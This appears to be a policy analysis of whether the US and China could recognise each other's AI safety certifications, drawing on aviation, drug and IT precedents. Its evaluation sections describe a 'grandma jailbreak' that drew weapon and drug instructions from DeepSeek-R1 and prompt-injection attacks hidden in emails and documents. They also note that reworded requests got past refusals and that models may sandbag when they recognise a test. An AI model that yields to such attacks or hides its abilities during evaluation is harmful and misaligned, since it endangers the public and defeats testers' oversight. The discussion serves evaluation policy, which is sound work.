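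Some Americans want more of this exchange. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025) proposes that the two countries share data on AI failures and hold joint exercises in which researchers try to misuse models. He argues that each country now repeats work the other has done, and that they could pool their scientific work without agreeing on rules. MacCarthy and Schonander also want the two countries to exchange testing methods regularly, without either making its own testing conditional on the other's.

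Castro's claim that none of this work requires trust seems too optimistic. A successful joint exercise would produce a list of working attacks that either country could use against the other. Sharing a test's general method is much less risky than sharing its results.

American caution already limits what China can learn. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their systems. Anthropic says it is adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, but the project included no Chinese institution when MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July. Amodei had also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The federal benchmark is classified, and the government's testing centre has stopped publishing its reports. If American certification came with a public standard, which a workable system would need, Chinese testers would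 have much more to study.

China would have to decide how closely to follow the American tests. A Chinese laboratory that adopted them wholesale would improve quickly, but it would also miss the problems they miss, so its recheck of a US-certified model would be much less useful.

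## How China has treated US approvals of aircraft, medicines and information technology

China has relied heavily on American approvals of aircraft, accepts foreign evidence about medicines under certain conditions, and gives foreign security certificates for computer products almost no weight. In some of the cases below, an American regulator judges Chinese work instead. These cases help to show whether a refusal is particular to China or something any importing country might do.

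### Aircraft: acceptance and validation

Before an airline can fly a new model of aircraft, a regulator must issue a type certificate confirming that the design meets safety rules. Boeing gets its certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For a Chinese airline to fly a Boeing model, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) must also approve the design, which it does by validating the FAA certificate.

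The arrangement began on very unequal terms. Under a 1991 agreement, China accepted almost every category of American-designed aircraft and part, while the United States accepted nothing designed in China, according to *What does The China-US IPA Bring to China* (Huang, 2019). The Americans promised to recognise Chinese approvals once they had confirmed that the Chinese system could produce equivalent results. In 1995 they began accepting small aircraft of up to 5,670 kilograms, commuter aircraft and a few types of equipment, and they did not extend this list until 2017. Kankanews, a Chinese news site, also reports that China fully accepted FAA export approvals in 1995, while the FAA accepted only a short list in return. China probably accepted these terms because its airlines needed Boeing's jets and it had no airliner of its own to sell.

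On 20 October 2005 the US and China signed a broader aviation safety agreement, which didn't make either country's certificates valid in the other. Under the FAA's *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America*, the two regulators first had to study each other's standards and systems. They could then write procedures for accepting each other's findings, but only in fields where they agreed that the two systems were "sufficiently equivalent or compatible". The procedures for aircraft design took effect 12 years later, on 17 October 2017.

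The FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017) provide three routes for a design that one regulator has already approved:

- *Acceptance.* The importing regulator treats the foreign approval as its own, and nobody has to apply. This covers minor design changes, many replacement parts and data for repairs.
- *Streamlined validation.* The importing regulator issues its own approval without a technical review, within 35 working days of acknowledging a complete application and receiving any fees.
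- *Technical validation.* The importing regulator reviews the design itself. It may review the first product of a given type in full, and it limits later reviews to the areas that need attention.

How much review a later product gets depends largely on a list of 15 "safety elements". These include a new use of existing technology, an exemption from a rule, and areas where the industry's methods of showing compliance are still changing. The CAAC does nothing if Boeing makes a minor change to a jet that China has already approved, but its engineers can examine a flight-control system that Boeing adds if it uses a known technology in a new way.

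Even in a technical review, the importing regulator is supposed to rely on the other's findings as far as it can. Each regulator checks a sample of the other's past approvals. Either regulator can end the procedures with 60 days' notice, and work completed before then remains valid. Manufacturers must hand over detailed design data, but the regulators promise to show it only to their own employees unless the owner consents in writing.

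After more than 30 years of handling American aircraft certificates, China still issues its own. According to the FAA's *Country Specific Steps to Obtain China Type Certificate (TC)* (2025), China's aviation regulator, the CAAC, decides which standards an American aircraft must meet and writes its own review plan.

### The review of the ARJ21

China wanted the United States to accept its airliners too, and the test case was the ARJ21, a regional jet with up to 90 seats from the state-owned manufacturer Comac, now called the C909. In 2010 the FAA began a "shadow" review, in which American officials watched the CAAC certify the aircraft. A shadow review assesses the foreign regulator to decide whether the United States can enter an agreement with it (FAA, 2018). It doesn't necessarily lead to an American certificate for the aircraft.

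The FAA randomly checked 53 of the more than 300 Chinese tests, according to *Jet closer to market-entry clearance* (Wang, 2015). The CAAC issued its certificate on 30 December 2014, but the FAA did not endorse the CAAC's procedures. Govindasamy and Miller reported for Reuters that the two regulators had clashed over technical and bureaucratic issues and that the review ended in early 2015. People close to Comac suspected the Americans of delaying partly for political and economic reasons. The FAA replied that it had never intended to certify the ARJ21 through this review. This reply describes the procedure fairly but doesn't explain why five years of observation produced no endorsement.

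In 2017 the FAA stopped its shadow reviews of China and opened its procedures to Chinese aircraft of every size. Huang, who works at a Chinese institute that trains aviation officials, warns Chinese readers not to celebrate too much. He argues that the FAA had only moved its scrutiny to a later stage, the full technical validation of the first Chinese product in each category.

Huang expects that for years the CAAC will mostly rely on American findings while the FAA looks closely at Chinese ones. The FAA's next step supports his view. Six weeks after the procedures took effect, it issued *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017), a list of subjects on which it wanted more evidence of the CAAC's competence. For large airliners, the list includes all the rules on flight performance and handling, and most of those on engines and equipment. China could draw up its own list. The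 procedures are the same for both countries, but they let each regulator trust the other as much as experience justifies.

### The C919

The C919 is Comac's competitor to the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. In 2012 the FAA said it would not consider accepting China's certificate for the aircraft until it had assessed the CAAC, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2012). The C919 has carried passengers in China since May 2023 and made its first international commercial flight, from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar, in 2026. Boursorama's *Avion C919* noted that neither American nor European regulators had approved the aircraft at that point.

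Europe seems closer to approving the C919. In April 2025 the head of the European Union's aviation regulator said certification would take three to six years and was unlikely before 2028, according to Australian Aviation's *China’s C919 narrow-body jet undergoes European flight tests*. By July 2026 European pilots were finishing their flight tests and had found "no major hardware risks", according to sources cited in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026). The Chinese aviation expert Li Hanming told a Hong Kong broadcaster that the remaining obstacle is political negotiation, not technology (UDN's *中國製C919未獲歐美認證 陸民航專家稱涉及政治談判*). He may be right that foreign regulators' opinion of the CAAC matters most, but that opinion is partly technical, since it depends on whether the CAAC's engineers catch the problems that European or American engineers would.

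Comac has found customers who don't need Western approval. Airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam fly nine of its C909s and have carried more than 700,000 passengers on them, according to Wu (2026), in *Beyond Western Validation*. But an executive of Malaysia Airlines' parent company said that certification by Western regulators would improve the C919's prospects (Chen (2026), in *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred*). So a certificate from a trusted regulator can help a manufacturer even in countries where that regulator has no authority. Moonshot might value an American certificate for Kimi for the same reason.

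China still needs foreign aircraft. Comac had delivered only 32 C919s by the end of 2025, while Airbus delivered roughly 100 narrow-body jets to Chinese customers in that year alone, according to Indulgexpress' *China's C919 goes global*. In May 2026 China confirmed an order for 200 Boeing jets. The C919's engines come from a joint venture between an American and a French company. If the CAAC refused to rely on the FAA at all, it would have to repeat years of work on aircraft that Chinese airlines are waiting for.

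### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The CAAC has also overruled an American certificate that it had relied on. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On 11 March the CAAC ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the model by 6 p.m. that day. It pointed out that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after take-off. The FAA said the same day that it still considered the 737 MAX airworthy, and grounded it only on 13 March, after most other countries had done so.

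China was also slow to let the aircraft return. The FAA cleared a modified version in November 2020, but the CAAC waited until December 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. The two countries were in a trade dispute for much of this time, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to safety concerns. The original grounding is easier to defend as a safety decision, since European regulators also grounded the aircraft a day later.

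The crashes also exposed a risk in relying on another regulator. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and investigators later criticised how it had supervised them. The 2017 procedures commit each regulator to accept the other's delegation system, so Chinese officials who accept an FAA finding may be relying on the judgment of Boeing's own employees. An American AI certificate would have the same weakness if the auditor mostly reviewed tests that the developer had run on its own model.

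### Medicines

China treats foreign medicines differently. It does not validate an American approval, but it may accept the clinical trials behind one.

In June 2017 China's drug regulator joined the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), of which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a founding member. A year later it won a seat on the council's management committee. Regulators and drug companies in the ICH write common technical guidelines, including rules on how to run and report trials. Member regulators agree to apply the guidelines, but they don't have to accept each other's approvals. A company can therefore submit much the same evidence to the US and Chinese regulators and get different decisions.

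In July 2018 the Chinese regulator published rules on foreign trial data. The applicant has to submit all its data, including unfavourable results, and the regulator may inspect the trial sites. The rules allow three outcomes:

- The regulator accepts the data in full if they are reliable, support the proposed use, and give no sign that the drug would work differently in Chinese patients.
- It accepts them in part if they are reliable but such differences are possible. The company then usually has to add a smaller study in Chinese patients, often called a bridging study.
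- It rejects them if they have serious problems of reliability or don't show that the drug is safe and effective. The company then needs a full set of trials for China.

Suppose an American company has tested a blood-pressure drug on 5,000 people in the United States and Europe. If an enzyme that breaks down the drug is less active in many Chinese people, China's regulator could ask for a trial of a few hundred patients in China to find the right dose. The company wouldn't have to repeat the whole testing programme, but the regulator would still decide for itself whether to approve the drug.

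China had a strong reason to accept more data from foreign drug trials. New foreign drugs had often reached Chinese patients years after American ones, partly because companies had to repeat trials in China. Shared trial rules made the foreign data easier to judge. National security was barely a concern. Trial records are commercially sensitive, but drug companies already give them to regulators around the world.

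China relies more on foreign approvals in one small area, the Boao Lecheng medical zone on the island of Hainan. Hospitals there can use certain urgently needed drugs and devices that a foreign regulator has approved and China has not. Hainan's provincial government authorises the imports, so foreign approval doesn't apply automatically, but a patient can receive an American drug largely because the FDA has approved it. China limits this reliance to selected hospitals, where doctors can monitor the patients and officials can stop the imports.

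#### The American refusal of sintilimab

The FDA has been at least as strict with evidence from China. Sintilimab is a cancer drug that the Chinese company Innovent developed with the American company Eli Lilly. They asked the FDA to approve it for use with chemotherapy against a common type of lung cancer. Their main trial had enrolled 397 patients, all in China.

In February 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should do more trials of the cancer drug sintilimab before the agency decided whether to approve it. The FDA refused approval in March and recommended a trial in several countries, because it doubted that the results would apply to American patients, who are more ethnically varied than those in the trial. The trial had also compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, although American patients could by then get a similar immune drug alongside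 their chemotherapy. It mainly measured how long the cancer took to grow, whereas the FDA wanted to know whether patients lived longer.

Both countries belonged to the ICH, so shared rules weren't enough. The United States also had little need for another drug of this type. In October 2023 the FDA approved toripalimab, a Chinese drug from the same family, for a cancer of the upper throat, even though its main trials were in Asia. That cancer is rare in the United States, and American patients had few treatments for it. The FDA was more willing to accept the foreign evidence when patients needed the drug and an American trial would have had trouble recruiting.

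### Information technology

Security certificates for computer products are the closest precedent in subject matter, and they offer much less encouragement.

Many governments test firewalls, smart cards and similar products against the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating how well a product protects itself and its data. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 countries, including the United States, accept each other's certificates, though mostly at the lower levels of assurance. China adopted the text of the standard as a national standard in 2001 but has never joined the arrangement. So a company whose firewall has an American certificate must have it tested again for China, even though the two countries use much the same standard.

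China's certification rules have become stricter over time. In 2008 it announced compulsory certification for 13 kinds of security product, to begin in May 2009. American, European and Japanese companies feared that Chinese testers would demand their source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built. A rival with the source code could copy the product, and an intelligence service could search it for flaws. After foreign governments protested, China delayed the rule by a year and limited it to products that government bodies buy. But the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 brought back a broader requirement. Sellers of listed equipment, such as certain routers, servers and firewalls, must now have it certified by a qualified Chinese body or pass that body's tests before selling it in China.

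Chinese officials can reject an American test even if they think it was done well. A router carries everything its owner sends, and China may be worried about the US government itself. Even a perfect test for accidental flaws wouldn't show whether an American agency had secretly asked for a deliberate flaw.

#### The WAPI dispute

In 2003 China tried to replace a foreign standard with its own, announcing that wireless devices sold in China would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security method, instead of the method in the international Wi-Fi standard. The international method had well-known weaknesses at the time, so the security argument was a serious one. But China shared WAPI's secret encryption algorithm with only a small group of Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of these companies, often a competitor, and share technical details with it.

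The rule was to apply fully from June 2004. Intel said it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China, and in March three members of President Bush's cabinet wrote to the Chinese government to object. In April China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely. It published the algorithm in 2006, but the International Organization for Standardization rejected WAPI as an international standard that year. Many phones sold in China still support WAPI alongside ordinary Wi-Fi.

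China gave way because it needed foreign chips and exported many wireless devices that had to work everywhere. It would have less reason to give way over AI models, since Chinese developers make strong ones and a chatbot used in China doesn't have to be compatible with one used in the United States.

#### Chinese laboratories and American electronics

The United States has also recently become less willing to rely on Chinese testing. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires tests of phones, routers and other electronics to make sure they don't cause harmful radio interference. Manufacturers can use a laboratory in China if an accreditation body the FCC trusts has approved that laboratory. The FCC estimated in 2025 that laboratories in China tested about 75% of the electronics sold in the United States.

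The US relied on laboratories in China without mutual recognition. The standard was American, the tests were routine, and it was convenient to test a phone near the factory that made it. But in May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognising laboratories that the Chinese government or certain other foreign entities own or control, with the ownership threshold set at 10%. In September it began to withdraw recognition from seven of them. The FCC argued that such laboratories could not be trusted to protect American communications networks, and it didn't first have to show that they had produced false results.

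The radio tests had not changed, so this reliance depended on political trust as well as technical competence. China could likewise stop recognizing an American AI auditor because of who owned it, even if its audits remained accurate.

### What made acceptance possible

| Case | Importer's need | Shared standard | Security fears | Secrets handed over | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American airliners in China | High | Largely | Low | Design data, with legal protection | China validates, but can ground them |
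| Chinese airliners in the United States | Low | Largely | Low | Design data, with legal protection | No American certificate yet |
| Foreign medicines in China | High | Yes | Low | Trial data | China may accept the data, but decides itself |
| Sintilimab in the United States | Low | Yes | Low | Trial data | Refused without new trials |
| Foreign security products in China | Mixed | Largely | High | Possibly source code | China requires its own tests |
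| Foreign Wi-Fi devices under WAPI | High | No | High | Technical details, to competitors | China dropped the requirement |
| Chinese laboratories testing American electronics | High | Yes | High since 2025 | Little | The United States accepted the results, then began to exclude laboratories |

These seven cases were hand-picked, so they can't prove a rule, but they suggest that the importer's need matters more than a shared standard. China and the United States shared most of the relevant standard in six of the seven, yet the outcomes range from routine acceptance to refusal. China relied most clearly on American or other foreign work for airliners that it can't yet build in sufficient numbers and for medicines that its patients wanted.

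Fear of spying or sabotage seems to be the biggest obstacle to relying on another country's tests and certificates. It kept China from accepting foreign security certificates and ended an arrangement for radio testing that American companies used every day. Having to disclose secrets is a smaller obstacle where the regulator can protect them. Boeing gives the CAAC design data under a written promise of confidentiality, whereas foreign software companies feared that their source code would reach a rival or a spy.

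Even where China accepted American work, it kept some power to decide for itself. The CAAC could ground the 737 MAX, and the Chinese drug regulator can ask for a bridging study. Chinese regulators have used American work mainly to reduce their own, and have rarely based a decision on it alone.

### Which case a frontier model resembles

A frontier model most resembles a computer security product. Companies connect it to their internal systems, it can send their data abroad, and its developer can change it remotely. China has its own models to use instead, and its officials have already warned about surveillance through an American AI tool. Based on this precedent, China would test an American model itself, even if the US had certified it.

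AI differs in an important way, though, because Common Criteria certification assesses how well a product resists attack, while AI safety certification would assess whether a model could help someone carry one out. China can protect its networks from an insecure American router by keeping it out, but keeping out an American model doesn't stop a criminal elsewhere from using it to attack China. China therefore has more reason to care about the safety of American models it doesn't import than about the security of routers it doesn't import. There is also no established international standard for dangerous capabilities that both countries could adopt, as they did with the Common Criteria. Secrecy is less of a problem for open-weight models.

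Aviation offers the most useful procedure because AI developers update their models constantly, and the 2017 rules already sort changes into those that need no foreign review, only paperwork, or review by engineers. But a new frontier model would trigger several of the 15 safety elements at once, since the technology is new and the methods of testing it are still changing. Almost every model would therefore go through technical validation, the slowest route. An AI model may also be obsolete within a year, and the aviation regulators took 12 years to get from a general agreement to working procedures.

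China also needs American AI models less than it needs American aircraft, and the leading American models aren't sold there. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whereas a regulator can ground every 737 MAX in its airspace in an afternoon.

The bridging study may be the best idea to borrow from medicine. A model's knowledge of virology is much the same in any language, so a Chinese regulator could accept an American test of what the model knows. Its refusals are less certain to carry over, because a model that refuses to help with a pathogen in English might comply when asked in Chinese, especially if its developer trained the refusals mostly on English examples. The regulator could rerun only the refusal tests, in Mandarin and perhaps in Cantonese, and avoid most of the work. It would still need to confirm that it was testing the certified version of the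 model.

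## What stands in the way of mutual recognition

A regulator can accept a bridging study on its own, but mutual recognition requires both governments to accept each other's work, and to keep accepting it when they dislike a result. Governments usually do this for ordinary products. Under a 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Union, for example, a German laboratory can test a radio against American rules and American officials will accept the result.

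### What the two countries could recognise

If Alibaba wanted to offer a new Qwen model in the United States, an agreement could save it work in several ways.

| What the United States accepts | Whose standard | Who decides | What happens to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports | American | An American body | A laboratory in Hangzhou runs the American tests, and an American body reads the report and decides whether to certify |
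| Certificates | American | A Chinese body | A Chinese body runs the American tests and issues a certificate that American hosts must honour |
| Equivalence of whole rules | Chinese | A Chinese body | Qwen passes the Chinese tests, and the United States treats that as enough |

Accepting test reports requires the least trust, because Americans still make the decision. Equivalence requires the most, because American officials would have to judge a whole foreign system and not just a laboratory. The 1998 agreement also covered inspections of drug factories, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not finish confirming that every EU country's inspectors met its requirements until 2019. The two sides set the work aside for much of that time, but they were allies and were recognising only factory inspections, not drug approvals.

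Any of these arrangements needs a standard that both countries accept, competent and independent testers, access to the model, and results that mean the same thing in both countries. It also needs checks after approval and a law that lets officials act on a foreign document. For frontier AI, the United States and China don't yet fully meet any of these conditions.

### A shared standard

The two countries worry about many of the same things. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents from before mid-2024 and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. This overlap is more useful to diplomats than to testers, because two governments can share a concern without agreeing on how to measure it or how much of it to tolerate. The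 American documents included President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded.

China's content-security test reveals little about a model's dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek's chatbot has completed China's filing, but the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, reports getting accurate instructions for fentanyl, anthrax and napalm from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers used a "grandma jailbreak", in which the user presents a dangerous request as a grandmother's bedtime story. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max also gave detailed recipes. The researchers made only a few attempts, in English, so the results don't show how often the models fail, but they show that a model can satisfy Chinese regulators and still give out such instructions.

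The reverse is also true, since excellent safeguards against biological weapons wouldn't get an American model through the Chinese test's political questions.

The two countries' standards conflict on political content. When the US Commerce Department's testing centre first evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it listed censorship among their possible risks to users and national security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Chinese regulators require some of the behaviour the American testers criticised. An agreement would therefore have to leave out political content and cover only shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

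In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) suggests that the United States and China start with standards for process and management, such as incident response plans, and considers safety thresholds better suited to groups of like-minded countries. This is realistic, but a certificate depends on a threshold, so the two countries would be postponing the hardest part. The usual route to an international standard is also slow. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work by consensus and typically revise a standard every five years, by which time the models it was written for will be obsolete.

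### American tests of Chinese models

American officials have already tested several Chinese models, which gives some idea of how far either country could trust the other's testers. The centre that ran the tests, now called CAISSI, was then called CAISI.

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The DeepSeek models lagged most in software engineering and cybersecurity. When testers used publicly known jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models gave detailed answers to harmful requests in 95–100% of tests, compared with 5–12% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

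In its next DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores using item response theory, a method from school examinations that treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that

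P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 gives it about 14 times the odds, so if DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

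CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with models that were two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Public questions may have been in a model's training data, so private tests can be better evidence, but outsiders can't check them.

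According to the Russian site Takoe Kino, critics said that nobody could reproduce the result because two of the nine benchmarks were closed, and those two showed the largest gaps. The complaint about secrecy is fair, but the claim about the gaps is wrong. DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 and 33 percentage points on the two closed benchmarks, and by 39 on a hacking benchmark that CAISI calls public. Another weakness, which the critics could have made more of, is that CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks.

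The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raised a more political objection, suggesting that CAISI probably had its own agenda. It pointed out that a private index showed a steady gap between the two countries, while CAISI's chart showed a widening one.

There is some evidence against deliberate bias. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Its next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was more favorable to China. CAISI found that this Chinese model matched an American one released six months earlier, and that in cybersecurity it matched one released only four months earlier. It was also probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

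Later in July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 was much worse at cyberattacks than the leading American models but better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

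A Chinese regulator could accept all these measurements and still distrust the institution that made them. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for evaluating foreign AI systems. The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models compared their cost and adoption as well as their security. A neutral safety certifier would have no reason to score cost and adoption, which are measures of commercial competition.

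US assessments of Chinese AI can look hostile from China. In September 2026 the Chinese magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* translated a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese AI release. In their introduction, the editors said that the supposed security threats were ultimately a way of lobbying the US government to suppress China. They were criticising the think tank, not CAISI, but CAISI would be the natural body to write the assessments.

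### Why two laboratories can get different results

Even if the two countries agreed on a standard and both had honest testers, their laboratories could still disagree about the same model, because a result depends heavily on how the test is run.

*Prompts* can change a score considerably. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, it included a short instruction from the developer on how to format the answers. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a laboratory that didn't know the best prompt could pass a model that it should have failed.

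Test scores also depend on which tools the model can use. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a hacking challenge by looking up the answer online. A laboratory that allows internet access may therefore record a higher score for a model that is no better at hacking. But cutting off access makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker would have it.

A test's computing budget limits how long a model can work on a task. CAISI says its scores on one popular programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in budget, prompts and the software that connects the model to its tools.

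The number of attempts is just as important. TechInformed reports that in the joint test, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, after the testers had given it initial access. If its true success rate is 10% and a single success is enough to fail the model, it becomes more likely to fail as the number of attempts increases.

| Attempts by each laboratory | Chance that a laboratory sees at least one success | Chance that two laboratories disagree |
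|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 30 | 96% | 8% |

An American and a Chinese laboratory making ten attempts each would reach opposite verdicts almost half the time, even if both did everything right. They would disagree less often with one attempt each, but mainly because both would usually miss the danger. An agreement would have to set a fixed and fairly high number of attempts, which makes each test more expensive.

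It would also have to specify how hard the testers try to break the model. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks, which hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents for the model to read. None succeeded. When CAISI used software that kept designing new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. CAISI had concluded from earlier experiments that testers should adapt their attacks to each system and try them more than once. A certificate that a model "resists hijacking" therefore means little unless it lists the attacks the testers tried.

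The wording of requests can matter as much. GLM-5.2 refused most of the cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but refused none of ten tasks to build a working attack on known software flaws. If one laboratory tested only the first kind of request and another only the second, they could reach opposite conclusions about whether the safeguards work.

Evaluators in the two countries may also test closed models under different conditions. CAISI measured the capabilities of American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary user can't do. A Chinese laboratory that tested the public version might see refusals where CAISI saw successful attacks, and rate the model as less capable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study that the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published in November, recommends that evaluators separate a model's harmful abilities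 from the risk that remains after safeguards. This would remove much of the confusion.

*Awareness of being tested* is harder to deal with. A model that recognised the American test but not the Chinese one might deliberately do worse on the American test, like the models TC260 mentions in Framework 3.0, and so hide an ability that the Chinese testers would see. Giving the model more attempts wouldn't help, because it would recognise the test each time. The American testers would have to disguise the test better or look inside the model for signs that it had recognised the test.

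Most of these differences have technical fixes. Two laboratories can test the same model, compare their records and rewrite the instructions until they understand why their results differ. The joint test of Kimi K3 shows that two friendly governments can work together on such an evaluation. It is less clear that the United States and China could, because comparing records would mean showing each other how their tests work and where models fail.

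### Access, distillation and espionage

Testers learn most when they have a model's weights, because they can retrain the model and run it without the developer's external filters. They can also keep their questions secret. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions. If CAISI had used Z.ai's API, Z.ai would have received every question.

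American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission, but a Chinese laboratory can't do the same with Claude or GPT. It would have to ask Anthropic or OpenAI for special access, perhaps to a version with some safeguards switched off, the kind of access CAISI had. An agreement that gave both countries equal access would therefore benefit China much more than the United States, though less so if more Chinese developers followed Alibaba and kept the weights of their best models private.

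The American companies would worry that someone might use such access to steal the weights, or that the laboratory might train a Chinese model on their model's answers. Thorough testing and copying a model by distillation both involve sending it thousands of difficult questions and keeping the answers, so the developer would have trouble telling from the questions alone which one the laboratory was doing.

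This fear is now official American policy. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to extract capabilities from American models, and said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). China called the accusation "groundless". The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) names the agencies as the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA.

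The NSA's part in this is awkward for any agreement, because the June order also gives it a central role in American testing. Having accused Moonshot of theft, the NSA would be a strange partner for the Chinese officials who certify Moonshot's models. The accusation that the Chinese government knew is more damaging, because it extends the suspicion from the companies to the state that would issue the certificates.

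On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that repeated the charge. The report found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction. It also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, so it doesn't attribute all of that progress to theft. Outsiders can't check the findings against the report's classified annex.

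Chinese officials have their own reasons to fear espionage. If American testers had access to the internals of a closed Chinese model that banks and ministries use, they could look for ways to manipulate it and pass what they found to the NSA. A promise of confidentiality would be harder to believe for AI models than for aircraft designs, because a flaw in a widely used model is much more useful to intelligence agencies than a wing design.

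Chips make the problem worse because a Chinese laboratory repeating a demanding American test would need comparable computing power, and the United States restricts Chinese access to the most advanced chips. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that there was fresh friction over these restrictions when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls. If the two leaders want quick results, they will probably choose farm trade over AI testing.

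A Chinese official who sees the chip restrictions as an attempt to hold China back will also suspect the motives behind an American safety test, especially if a Chinese model fails it.

### Checks after approval and legal authority

A government that accepts a foreign certificate also needs to hear quickly if the model proves dangerous. If a Chinese bank discovered that a certified American model could be tricked into moving money, American officials would want to know that day. The World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses in only six of the 24 countries it examined. Seven had such arrangements for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders. In September the United States proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that threaten national security, but an ordinary fault in a certified model might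 never qualify.

Recognition would also need a rule about suspension. Each government will insist on being able to suspend a certified model in an emergency, as China's aviation regulator did when it grounded the 737 MAX. But if either could do so without giving evidence, a developer couldn't rely on the certificate. The agreement could require a government that suspends a model to share its reasons within a few days, though a government whose reasons came from intelligence sources would probably refuse.

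No US agency has the power to accept a Chinese certificate in place of an American one, because no American certificate exists. A law creating one would have to specify whether foreign certificates count. Congress set a precedent in medicine in 2012, when it passed a law letting the FDA rely on inspections by foreign governments. A similar clause for Chinese AI tests would be much harder to pass, because members of Congress would have the November report to consider when they voted.

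The legal obstacle in China looks smaller. The Interim Measures make no provision for foreign certificates, but the CAC and the other bodies that issued the Measures could amend the Measures to accept them without waiting for the legislature, once China had a safety requirement that such a certificate could satisfy.

### The World Internet Conference's scores

Indicator 5.4 of the World Internet Conference study appears to address the question directly. It covers "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement capacity". A team led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge used public information up to 31 August 2026 to place each country in one of five tiers: S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries, so at most seven, reached tier S or A, which the study calls "relatively stable arrangements".

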